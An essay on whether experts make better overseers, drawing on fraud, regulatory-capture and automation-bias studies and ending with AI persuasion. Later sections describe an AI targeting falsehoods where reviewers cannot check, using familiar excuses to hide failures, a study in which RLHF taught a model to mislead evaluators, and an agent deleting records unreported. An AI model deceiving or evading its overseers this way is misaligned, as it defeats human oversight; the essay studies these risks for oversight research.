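In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015) studied 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme raised $14.7 million and lasted about three years. The researchers used court filings and press releases to record whether the victims included the fraudster's friends or family (10.6% of schemes), people of the same religion (10.4%), people of the same ethnicity (7.2%) or clients of a legitimate business (1.0%).

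Those figures add up to 29%. The SEC mentioned an affinity link in at most that share of the cases, because a scheme could fall into more than one category. About 10% of schemes did, so the paper's figure of 46% for schemes with either an affinity link or elderly victims is too high, because it adds up all the categories. Even an accurate share couldn't show that affinity links are dangerous without a comparison. If people also learn of 29% of their honest investments from friends and fellow worshippers, those recommendations are no riskier than any others.

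The researchers also examined which features were associated with longer and larger schemes. The table converts their estimates into percentages, with other features of the schemes held constant.

| Feature of the scheme | How long it lasted | How much it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Each affinity link | 20% longer | No clear difference |
| Elderly targets | 35% longer | No clear difference |
| Marketing through mass media | 40% shorter | No clear difference |
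| Paid recruiters or rewards for referrals | No clear difference | 61% more |

Schemes with more affinity links lasted longer but were not clearly larger. Each link was associated with an estimated 28% more money, but this could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the schemes may have lasted longer because members trusted the fraudster for longer. But the study counted a scheme as over when the SEC first went to court, so members may have discovered the fraud as quickly as anyone else and kept it within the group. Either behavior would be bad in an overseer, but only continued trust would be a failure to notice manipulation.

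The geographic evidence is just as hard to interpret. Utah, where many people share a religion, had 5.6 schemes per million people, the highest rate of any state. But after the researchers adjusted for population, income, policing and other differences, states with more religious adherents had fewer schemes.

### Madoff's investors

Many of Madoff's individual investors knew him, or knew of him, through country clubs, Jewish charities and friends in New York and Florida. He was treasurer of Yeshiva University's board of trustees. Another trustee, Ezra Merkin, chaired the university's investment committee and ran a fund that passed its clients' money, including the university's, to Madoff. A colleague with a long career in finance could reassure any trustee who had doubts about the fund.

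The steady returns that made Markopolos suspicious were presumably part of Madoff's appeal to investors who trusted him. Deason and colleagues mention a letter that influenced the judge who sentenced Madoff. It described how he had put his arm around an 86-year-old widow and told her that her money was safe.

Working in finance didn't by itself make people trust Madoff, since many firms in his industry didn't believe him and stayed away. Merkin had professional knowledge and personal ties, and he earned large fees from the arrangement, so we can't tell from his decision which of the three mattered most.

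### How regulators come to share an industry's outlook

Paid overseers rarely invest their savings with the people they check, but they can still become too close to them. In regulatory capture, an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The traditional explanation is self-interest, such as a regulator's hope of a better-paid job in the industry. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators can also adopt an industry's outlook sincerely, without anyone bribing them or winning them over with evidence. Kwak calls this cultural capture.

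He describes three mechanisms: regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as part of their own group (identity), look up to (status) or know socially (relationships). In his example, a regulator meets a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much and may send her children to the same school, none of which affects whether the bank is right.

Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

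The experiments Kwak cites are suggestive. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. People offered more money to players whom researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random. Supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on the productivity of colleagues who could watch them, as long as they often worked together. However, these experiments measured generosity, trust and effort, whereas an overseer has to judge whether a claim is true.

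Kwak accepts that proving cultural capture decided a policy will usually be impossible, because regulators always have other reasons for their beliefs. Kwak (2016) also concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that data on matters such as whose children go to school together are hard to find.

He expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complicated and the agency has little capacity to examine it. If he is right, knowing the subject should reduce the danger, because a regulator who can test a bank's risk model has less need to rely on the reputation of whoever built it. But regulators often learn the subject by working in the industry, where they can also form ties that expose them to capture.

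### Examiners with ties to the people they examine

In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) come closest to separating those ties from knowledge. They studied over 19,000 SEC reviews of companies' financial statements. Most of the accountants who did the reviews had worked for one of the four largest accounting firms, which audit most public companies. A former Deloitte accountant might review one company that Deloitte had audited and another that KPMG had audited. She would have the same knowledge of accounting in both reviews, but a tie only to the first company's auditor.

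Review teams with such a tie were about 30% less likely to catch errors in statements that companies later had to correct. These teams asked fewer questions about the parts that turned out to be wrong, and when they did ask, the company was less likely to make a correction. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, an account of the published study, gives a larger difference, in which connected teams flagged 16% to 19% of errors, compared with 32% for other teams. The effect was strongest in reviewers' first three to five years at the SEC.

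In the McCombs School of Business's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, one of the researchers points out that this happened even when reviewers had no financial incentive or continuing relationship with the auditor, and suggests that their old professional identities weakened over time. That would fit Kwak's account. But reviewers may also have learned their old firm's way of treating doubtful items and so seen nothing odd about it. They would then have shared the auditor's blind spots and needn't have felt any loyalty, and these habits would also fade with time.

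The connected teams may also have been less suspicious in general, without being worse at telling good statements from bad. For example, if the unconnected teams wrongly objected to 10% of sound statements and the connected teams to 4%, both would have a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 and would differ only in how readily they objected. But the researchers also found that connected reviewers' comments were of lower quality, which suggests that they weren't just objecting less often. Even the unconnected teams missed about two-thirds of the errors, so removing the tie would still leave most errors undetected.

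Future employers can influence overseers as well as past ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave to join the law firms that file applications. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, and were also more lenient towards other firms near the one they joined. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners couldn't have done this by picking strong ones. Patents they granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of weaker inventions.

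The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring more examiners, so the examiners probably had jobs in mind. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that social norms could produce the same pattern without an explicit deal. An examiner who approves a weak patent to please a future employer may know that it is weak, in which case oversight has failed even though nobody deceived her.

In other studies, regulators who moved between government and the private sector enforced the rules at least as strictly as their colleagues. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. Lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of the researchers' scale of specialisation,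 rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages. These lawyers had also been more likely to charge the chief executive. In a smaller dataset, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms got much the same results as their colleagues. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found stricter enforcement among senior federal regulators who had moved between the public and private sectors.

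These findings can be reconciled. A lawyer who wins large damages in court shows future employers what she can do, whereas nobody outside the SEC is likely to admire an accountant for a question she asked about a footnote. deHaan and colleagues studied only cases that the SEC had already decided to bring, so they couldn't have detected leniency in choosing which cases to drop. They also compared lawyers from private practice with everyone else across all their cases, and that average could have hidden leniency shown only to clients of the lawyers' own former firms. Kubic and colleagues looked for ties like these and found a large effect. Having worked in an industry may therefore be much less of a problem than reviewing work by people from one's old firm.

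### Reviewers of AI systems

The closest counterpart in AI oversight is a reviewer who used to work with the people who built the system. Suppose an engineer who spent two years training a model now reviews its safety tests. In the test report, her former colleagues dismiss one failure as "an artefact of the test environment". She often used that phrase herself, usually correctly, so she moves on. An equally skilled reviewer from another company might ask how they knew. Her former colleagues may be sincere, but an AI system that had learned which explanations its reviewers accept could use the same phrase to cover up a real failure.

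Something like affinity fraud could also happen without a fraudster. For example, a respected programmer might recommend a coding agent to her colleagues, who start using it because she does. Each of them assumes someone else has checked what the agent can change without permission. When it deletes some customer records, the team restores them from a backup and tells nobody, partly to spare her embarrassment.

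A reviewer may also come to treat the system as a colleague. After six months with an assistant that uses her team's abbreviations and refers to the team's old arguments, she may check its work as lightly as she would check a teammate's. That is reasonable if she has regularly found out whether its work was right, but a mistake if she is relying on its familiar writing style. Shared jargon is a rough sign of shared experience among people because it takes them time to pick up, but a language model can copy it from a few documents.

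Accountants and patent examiners are only a rough guide to how reviewers of AI systems will behave. Close ties also have advantages. Chris Rudge caught the invented book in Deloitte's report partly because he knew a colleague's work. A reviewer who has lunch with the developers may hear about a failed test that never reached the official report, though she may also be reluctant to pass it on. According to an SEC alert on affinity fraud, people inside the group are sometimes in the best position to stop the fraud but may hesitate to report it, especially when someone they look up to is involved.

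An AI company could test how a reviewer's ties to her former team affect her judgment. It could plant the same faults in work from that team and from a team she has never met, and mix in sound work from both. If she missed more faults in her old team's work and raised fewer false alarms about it, she might only be giving her former teammates the benefit of the doubt. If she missed more faults but raised just as many false alarms, she would be worse at judging her old team's work, even though she probably knows it better.

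## Do experts reject wrong AI advice more often than novices?

In experiments with AI advice, researchers can give experts and novices the same wrong answer, while fraud surveys can't show how many fraudsters each victim met. The participants also have no ties to the AI system, so loyalty can't explain why they accept its advice, as it might explain a regulator's leniency. Most of these experiments have tested doctors.

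*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 medical studies, each with at least 30 participants. Expertise was the most commonly studied factor, examined in 34 of them. Ten studies compared how experts and non-experts responded to AI advice. Experts followed it less in five, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

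These counts don't show whether experts can tell good advice from bad. The most common measure of clinicians' behaviour was how often they agreed with the system, and an expert who agrees less may be catching its mistakes or ignoring its good advice. AI assistance improved non-experts' performance more in six studies, experts' performance more in two, and both about equally in nine. Experts would often gain less even if they used the advice perfectly, since they make fewer mistakes to correct.

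### Radiologists and wrong mammogram suggestions

The best-known experiment had only 27 participants, too few for that review. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

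| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would miss this difference. Inexperienced readers were also more likely to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the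 moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the very experienced ones.

Even so, the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced reader would get about 62% of the 40 test mammograms right and a very experienced one about 71%. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the inexperienced readers would have scored higher by always following them.

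Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. Inexperienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, but some might have misread the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions anyway. The very experienced readers may have resisted the wrong advice better, or they may just have been better at reading mammograms.

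In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that no patient's care depended on the readings and that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. Rarer errors could be more dangerous, though, because a radiologist who hasn't seen a bad suggestion for a month has less reason to be careful than one who has seen four by lunchtime.

A system can also mislead experts by failing to point something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This study does have an unaided baseline, but it was small and didn't compare experienced readers with novices.

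### How often experienced doctors give up a right answer

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden first looked at 21 photographs of eardrums without advice and decided whether each showed an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum or a normal ear. They then saw the same photographs again with suggestions from a fictitious AI system, which was right about 18 and wrong about three.

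The researchers summarised the effect of the wrong suggestions in an "automation bias" ratio and interpreted a ratio above 1 as showing that the system misled people. Across all groups, participants started with the right answer and saw a wrong suggestion 322 times. They gave up the right answer 174 times and kept it 148 times, so the ratio was 174 divided by 148, or about 1.2. The second row of the table converts each group's ratio into the share of right answers it gave up.

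| | Students | Doctors, up to 5 years | Doctors, 6 to 10 years | Doctors, 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Accuracy on the three photographs, before advice | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Accuracy on the three photographs, after advice | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors had a ratio of 0.9, which means that they gave up nearly half of their right answers when the suggestions were wrong. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors, whose ratio was below 1. The doctors resisted wrong advice better than the students did, but only by about 11 percentage points.

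The wrong advice also lowered the experienced doctors' accuracy slightly more than the students', by 20 percentage points compared with 18, because the doctors had more right answers to lose. They were still right more often than the students, 36% of the time compared with 17%, so a hospital should still choose them if it wants the most accurate answers when the system fails. But a faulty system would add about the same amount of harm with either group.

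The experienced doctors were also better at using correct advice. When their first answer was wrong, they rejected correct suggestions about 40% of the time, compared with about 52% for students, so they weren't just more stubborn. However, the results for wrong advice rest on three photographs, which were harder than the rest even without advice.

Results from radiography point the same way but are less reliable. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers assessed X-rays of arms and hands. The AI system was real and had done well in the laboratory, but it got only 12 of these 21 examinations right. Participants gave an opinion, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the system, and then saw its verdict. When the system was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and radiographers'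 by 4.3. When it was right, students gained 13.0 points and radiographers 14.7.

The radiographers therefore seem to have lost less than the students from bad advice and gained about as much from good advice, even though they changed their minds less often. But they made only 39 final decisions after a wrong verdict, so their 4.3-point loss amounts to about two decisions. Rainey and colleagues also gave every examination equal weight, regardless of how many people had judged it. Pooling all the decisions instead reduces the losses to about 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers, leaving little difference between the groups.

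The largest difference between experts and novices appeared in the smallest experiment, reported in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In it, 21 clinicians decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For half the cases, software highlighted relevant passages in the child's records and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training made the right decision 66.7% of the time and trainees never did.

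Those percentages represent four right decisions out of six by the trained clinicians and none out of four by the trainees. One of the two cases that the software got wrong also included, by mistake, a sentence saying that the child had autism, and two of the trained clinicians' four right decisions were about that child. When the software was right, the trained clinicians did worse than the trainees (9 out of 16 compared with 11 out of 16). They may have distrusted the software whether or not it was right, but there were too few decisions to tell.

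### What a course in AI and sixty patients taught doctors

Experienced doctors often follow wrong advice, but training them to question AI systems might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

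Doctors with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those with the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases would have been about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the others. The doctors didn't have to consult the model and could also use their usual reference works.

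A medical degree and a course in AI were not enough to protect these doctors, but the trial can't show whether either helped. Sánchez notes that it had no group without AI training, and it also had no medical novices. The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

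Doctors might learn to distrust a faulty system by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with an invented disease and drug. In their first experiment, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half not very sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

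The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the right answer for both was 50.

The doctors' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover but only 14 of the 30 "low" ones, because fewer of the "low" patients had received a drug that worked. To discover the mistake, the doctor would have had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients, and do the same for the untreated.

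In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones, when the right answer was zero. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public.

The doctors averaged more than ten years of professional experience but had no knowledge of the disease. The experiments therefore test whether a medical career improves people's reasoning about evidence in general, and they provide no evidence that it does. A cardiologist might have objected at once to a false label on a heart patient. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been a sensible way to deal with an unfamiliar disease, since doctors usually have good reason to trust established classifications. This justifies the treatment decisions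 better than the ratings, which the doctors gave after they had seen the results.

The experiments also show that learning the outcome of each decision helps reviewers less when the advice has influenced which decisions they make. If a bank's AI system labels some applicants as bad risks and the loan officer turns them down, she will never find out whether they would have repaid.

### The cost of resisting advice

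Rejecting wrong advice helps little if people also reject correct advice. Leroy and colleagues mention an early set of studies in which non-experts, but not experts, preferred algorithms' decisions to people's. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research which found that experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

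Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, looked for the same problem in 22 doctors who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Among doctors who changed their answers after seeing correct advice, experts were significantly more likely than the others to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The two groups did not differ significantly in following wrong advice. When asked why they had disregarded the system, examiners often couldn't give a specific reason and said that it "did not feel right".

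*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a larger difference between dermatology professionals judging skin cases and non-experts doing a task about art. The professionals were much better at sticking with correct answers when given misleading advice, but they hardly ever accepted correct advice when their first answer was wrong.

The next table compares the results with those for ear infections and gives each group's sensitivity (d′), which measures how well the group tells good advice from bad.

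| Group | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Right advice refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear infections, students | 58% | 52% | −0.3 |
| Ear infections, doctors with 11 years or more | 47% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Barrett's oesophagus, non-experts | 29% | 62% | 0.3 |
| Barrett's oesophagus, experts | 28% | 72% | 0.0 |
| Art, non-experts | 33% | 69% | −0.1 |
| Skin conditions, professionals | 15% | 90% | −0.2 |

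A negative d′ means that people deferred to wrong advice more readily than to right advice. This can happen even to sensible people if the AI's mistakes fall on the hardest cases, where people are least sure of their own judgment, as happened with the eardrums.

Only the ear infection results show experience making people more discerning. The dermatology professionals rejected wrong advice far more often than the non-experts did, but they rejected right advice even more often. The professionals were judging skin while the non-experts were judging art, so the difference between the groups may have come from the tasks. The Barrett's oesophagus figures are limited because there were only four experts, and they received wrong advice after a right first answer just 18 times.

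Individual non-experts in the art task showed the same trade-off. Those who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of about −0.4). The correlation was weaker among the dermatology professionals.

Confidence may explain part of the pattern. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. In the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, experts were more confident than non-experts regardless of how well they performed. People who reject wrong advice because they are confident, rather than because they see the error, may also reject correct advice.

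Rejecting good advice does more harm as AI systems improve. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

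### Tutors and quiz players

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in education. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort rather than talent. All participants first studied guidelines on good praise, then judged 20 examples without help and 80 with advice from GPT-4, which was right four times out of five.

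The published averages suggest that tutors over-relied on advice less than lay people (66.0% versus 74.4%) and under-relied on it more (19.5% versus 13.1%). But these averages include the round without advice, when nobody could have relied on it. They also count people who would have been wrong anyway, so comparing mistakes with and without advice is more informative.

Tutors were misled less by wrong AI advice than lay people were, but they also benefited less from correct advice. On examples the AI got wrong, advice raised tutors' error rate from 52% to about 70% and lay people's from 54% to about 80%. On examples the AI got right, advice lowered tutors' error rate from 25% to about 18% and lay people's from 22% to about 11%.

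Because the AI was usually right, its advice helped the lay people more, raising their overall accuracy by about four percentage points, compared with two for the tutors. If each group had kept making mistakes at the same rates, the tutors would have done better only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. An organisation with a reliable system might therefore prefer reviewers who trust it, but someone who tampered with the system could push its accuracy below that threshold.

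The tutors were probably not experts in this task. Their average age was 22. Without advice they were right 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the lay people, so their resistance can't have come from being better at judging praise. They may have felt that a trained tutor ought to trust her own opinion, which would make this another case of people feeling like experts without knowing more.

The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* had more obvious expertise, since a quiz quickly shows who knows the answers. They too lost more by ignoring the AI than by believing it, missing 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it and being misled at a rate of 1.7%. The gap between players' trust and the AI's performance was 8% for stronger players and 22% for weaker ones. Players' trust also improved by about 10% between the first round and the seventh.

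These tasks are simpler than much professional oversight. A senior programmer reviewing an AI system's code can run it, and a lawyer can look up the cases that a draft contract relies on. Experts who make such checks could benefit more from their expertise than a tutor who was shown a single sentence of praise. Participants who doubted the advice in these experiments also got no counterargument, whereas a language model can argue for a false answer.

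### Why years of experience are a rough measure of skill

Researchers usually identify medical experts by their years in practice or level of training, and Jackson and colleagues found that the definition differed from study to study. In the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, the "non-experts" had practised for an average of 10 years and treated an average of 19 cases of the disease, compared with 15 years and 33 cases for the experts. Many hospitals would call both groups experienced, so the lack of a clear difference in over-reliance is weak evidence about real beginners.

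A doctor's years of clinical work also don't necessarily reflect experience with ears, as Hedman and colleagues point out. Without advice, the medical students in their study diagnosed 64% of the eardrums correctly, compared with 61% for doctors with up to five years of experience, 64% for those with six to ten, and 69% for those with eleven or more. The first decade of a medical career seems not to have improved accuracy on this task.

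One likely reason is a lack of feedback. A family doctor who mistakes harmless fluid for an infection will probably prescribe antibiotics, and the child will probably recover, so the doctor may never discover the mistake. Quiz players hear the right answer soon after they give theirs, which may be why the stronger ones knew when to trust the AI.

Experience also tends to come with age, seniority and confidence. A doctor with twenty years' experience may reject a suggestion because she knows the condition well or because she is used to going unchallenged. Her accuracy without AI help would be a better measure of her knowledge. On the three photographs that the AI got wrong in the ear experiment, accuracy before any advice was 35% among students and 56% among the most experienced doctors. The share of correct answers they kept after seeing the AI's advice was also higher among the most experienced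 doctors, at 53% compared with 42% for students.

Skill can decline even as experience grows. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics began using AI to help find growths called adenomas in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change, but only 22.4% of the time in the three months after it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this evidence is only preliminary. But if the decline is real, an overseer's years of experience may become a less reliable guide to her ability to catch the system's mistakes the longer she works with it.

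## Do results on AI mistakes carry over to AI persuasion?

In most of the medical experiments, the AI system gave wrong advice without arguing for it, and nobody had put the mistakes where the doctors were least likely to catch them. A system trying to mislead its overseer could argue for its false answers and choose ones the overseer was unlikely to catch. An expert who does better than a novice against honest errors might not keep that advantage against such a system.

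### Falsehoods the reviewer can't check

Suppose an AI system writes a report recommending a new lining for a city's water pipes. A pipe engineer can check 70% of the report's claims, and she catches every false one among them. She accepts 90% of the claims she can't check, because the ones she could check were correct. A city budget accountant can check only 20% of the claims, and he accepts 60% of the others.

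| | Engineer | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the reviewer can check | 70% | 20% |
| Uncheckable claims the reviewer accepts | 90% | 60% |
| Falsehoods accepted if they are scattered at random | 30% × 90% = 27% | 80% × 60% = 48% |
| Falsehoods accepted if the reviewer can't check any of them | 90% | 60% |

The engineer is a much better reviewer than the accountant if the falsehoods are unintentional errors scattered through the report, but the accountant does better if the system knows what each reviewer can check and puts every falsehood somewhere else. The system could erase the engineer's advantage without targeting every falsehood. If it put about 41% of them where the reviewer couldn't check and the rest fell at random, both reviewers would accept 53% of all the falsehoods.

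This reversal depends on the two invented acceptance rates. If the engineer accepted only 50% of the claims she couldn't check, she would let through 15% of the scattered falsehoods and 50% of the aimed ones, fewer than the accountant in both cases. Researchers would have to measure how readily real experts and novices accept claims they can't check, and experts could turn out to accept them more readily or less. The engineer may become more trusting after checking 70 claims and finding them all true. Those checks are good evidence about the other 30 if mistakes are random, but almost none if the system knew which 70 she would check. Or she may know exactly where her knowledge stops, and call a chemist when the report turns to toxicity.

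At these rates, the accountant's suspicion would also lead him to reject 32% of the true claims, compared with 3% for the engineer. And the system can't always choose what to lie about. If it has to hide the fact that the lining cracks in frost, and the engineer can check that, it can't lie about something else instead.

### A model that learned what reviewers test

An AI system's falsehoods can be tailored to mislead people even if the system doesn't plan it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for output that people approve of. In one task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

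The students misjudged 31% of the programs the model wrote before this training and 46% of those it wrote afterwards. Their approval rate rose by 14 percentage points, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The trained model had learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed all the students' tests. Its programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for.

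The researchers had partly built this result into the training. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that the students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. It did little to train the model to get harder cases right, but real students did then approve the faulty programs.

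In the other task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to check a language model's answer against a long passage. Here the reward for training the language model came from a second model, which predicted people's actual judgements. The freelancers accepted 41% of the language model's wrong answers before this training and 65% after it. The language model had learned to pick out or make up supporting evidence.

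Wen and colleagues didn't compare these reviewers with people who knew less. Someone who can't program couldn't have tested the code at all, so the model's training might not have changed how often the code fooled them. If so, this kind of training would reduce the advantage of knowing how to program without making programmers worse reviewers than novices.

### Arguing with an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues tested what happens when the system argues. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. The advisor was usually a language model that was allowed to say false things.

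In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often a language model won the fifth argument. In the first two experiments, the participant was unsure about the fifth question. In the third, the participant was right and, on average, 95% confident. In the fourth, the participant was about as confident but equally likely to be right or wrong.

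| Experiment | Participants | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Advisor always right before | Advisor right half the time | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults recruited online | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

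In the first experiment, the last conversation raised participants' average confidence from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. After such a conversation, an overseer would feel she had looked into the matter properly.

The third experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether results from experiments with bare advice carry over to persuasion. Another 217 students saw only a message from an AI assistant stating that a particular answer was correct. On the last question, where the assistant was always wrong, the bare message persuaded 17% of participants and the conversation persuaded 42%. Experiments in which a system only names a diagnosis may therefore greatly understate how much a system that argues could sway people.

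However, argument can also help people judge whether an answer is true. When participants who got no feedback disagreed with the advisor in the first four conversations, they adopted the advisor's answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. With bare messages, the figures were 25% and 32%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9 for conversations and −0.2 for messages. Participants felt sure of their own answers to these questions. On the last question of the first two experiments, where they were unsure, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones.

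Students who got no feedback resisted many of an always-wrong advisor's false claims, but this didn't make them any warier of the advisor on the last question. Even participants who had learned that their advisor was always wrong couldn't say why, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception almost equally likely on a seven-point scale (5.7 and 5.9).

### Confidence, knowledge and effort

Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that a language model talked people out of a right answer about 82% of the time when they were 50% confident in it and 60% of the time when they were 90% confident. Confident people were only slightly more resistant to correction. When their first answer was wrong, the model corrected people 83% of the time at 50% confidence and 77% of the time at 90%. Sensitivity, or how well people told right advice from wrong, was therefore about 0.5 for the confident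 participants and close to zero for the unsure ones.

This somewhat supports the protective view, since confidence in a right answer often comes from knowing why it is right. But an organisation couldn't use confidence to choose overseers, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The researchers also asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher on a subject gave more accurate answers about it and felt more confident in them, but they were not significantly harder to persuade when the three subjects were pooled (p = .40). On probability, they were slightly easier to persuade.

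This doesn't show that professionals have no protection. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", and most of the participants were psychology undergraduates. Each step up the scale also went with only about one more point of confidence out of 100. An extra 40 points of confidence lowered persuasion by about 22 percentage points, so one point should lower it by about half a percentage point, too little for these experiments to have detected.

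Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people like to think hard, did predict resistance. The advisor succeeded about four percentage points less often with people who scored one standard deviation higher. This fits the view that resisting manipulation is a separate skill, but the effect is small given that the model persuaded unsure participants most of the time. After the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, the effect on whether people switched answers narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold, though the effect on how far their confidence moved met it.

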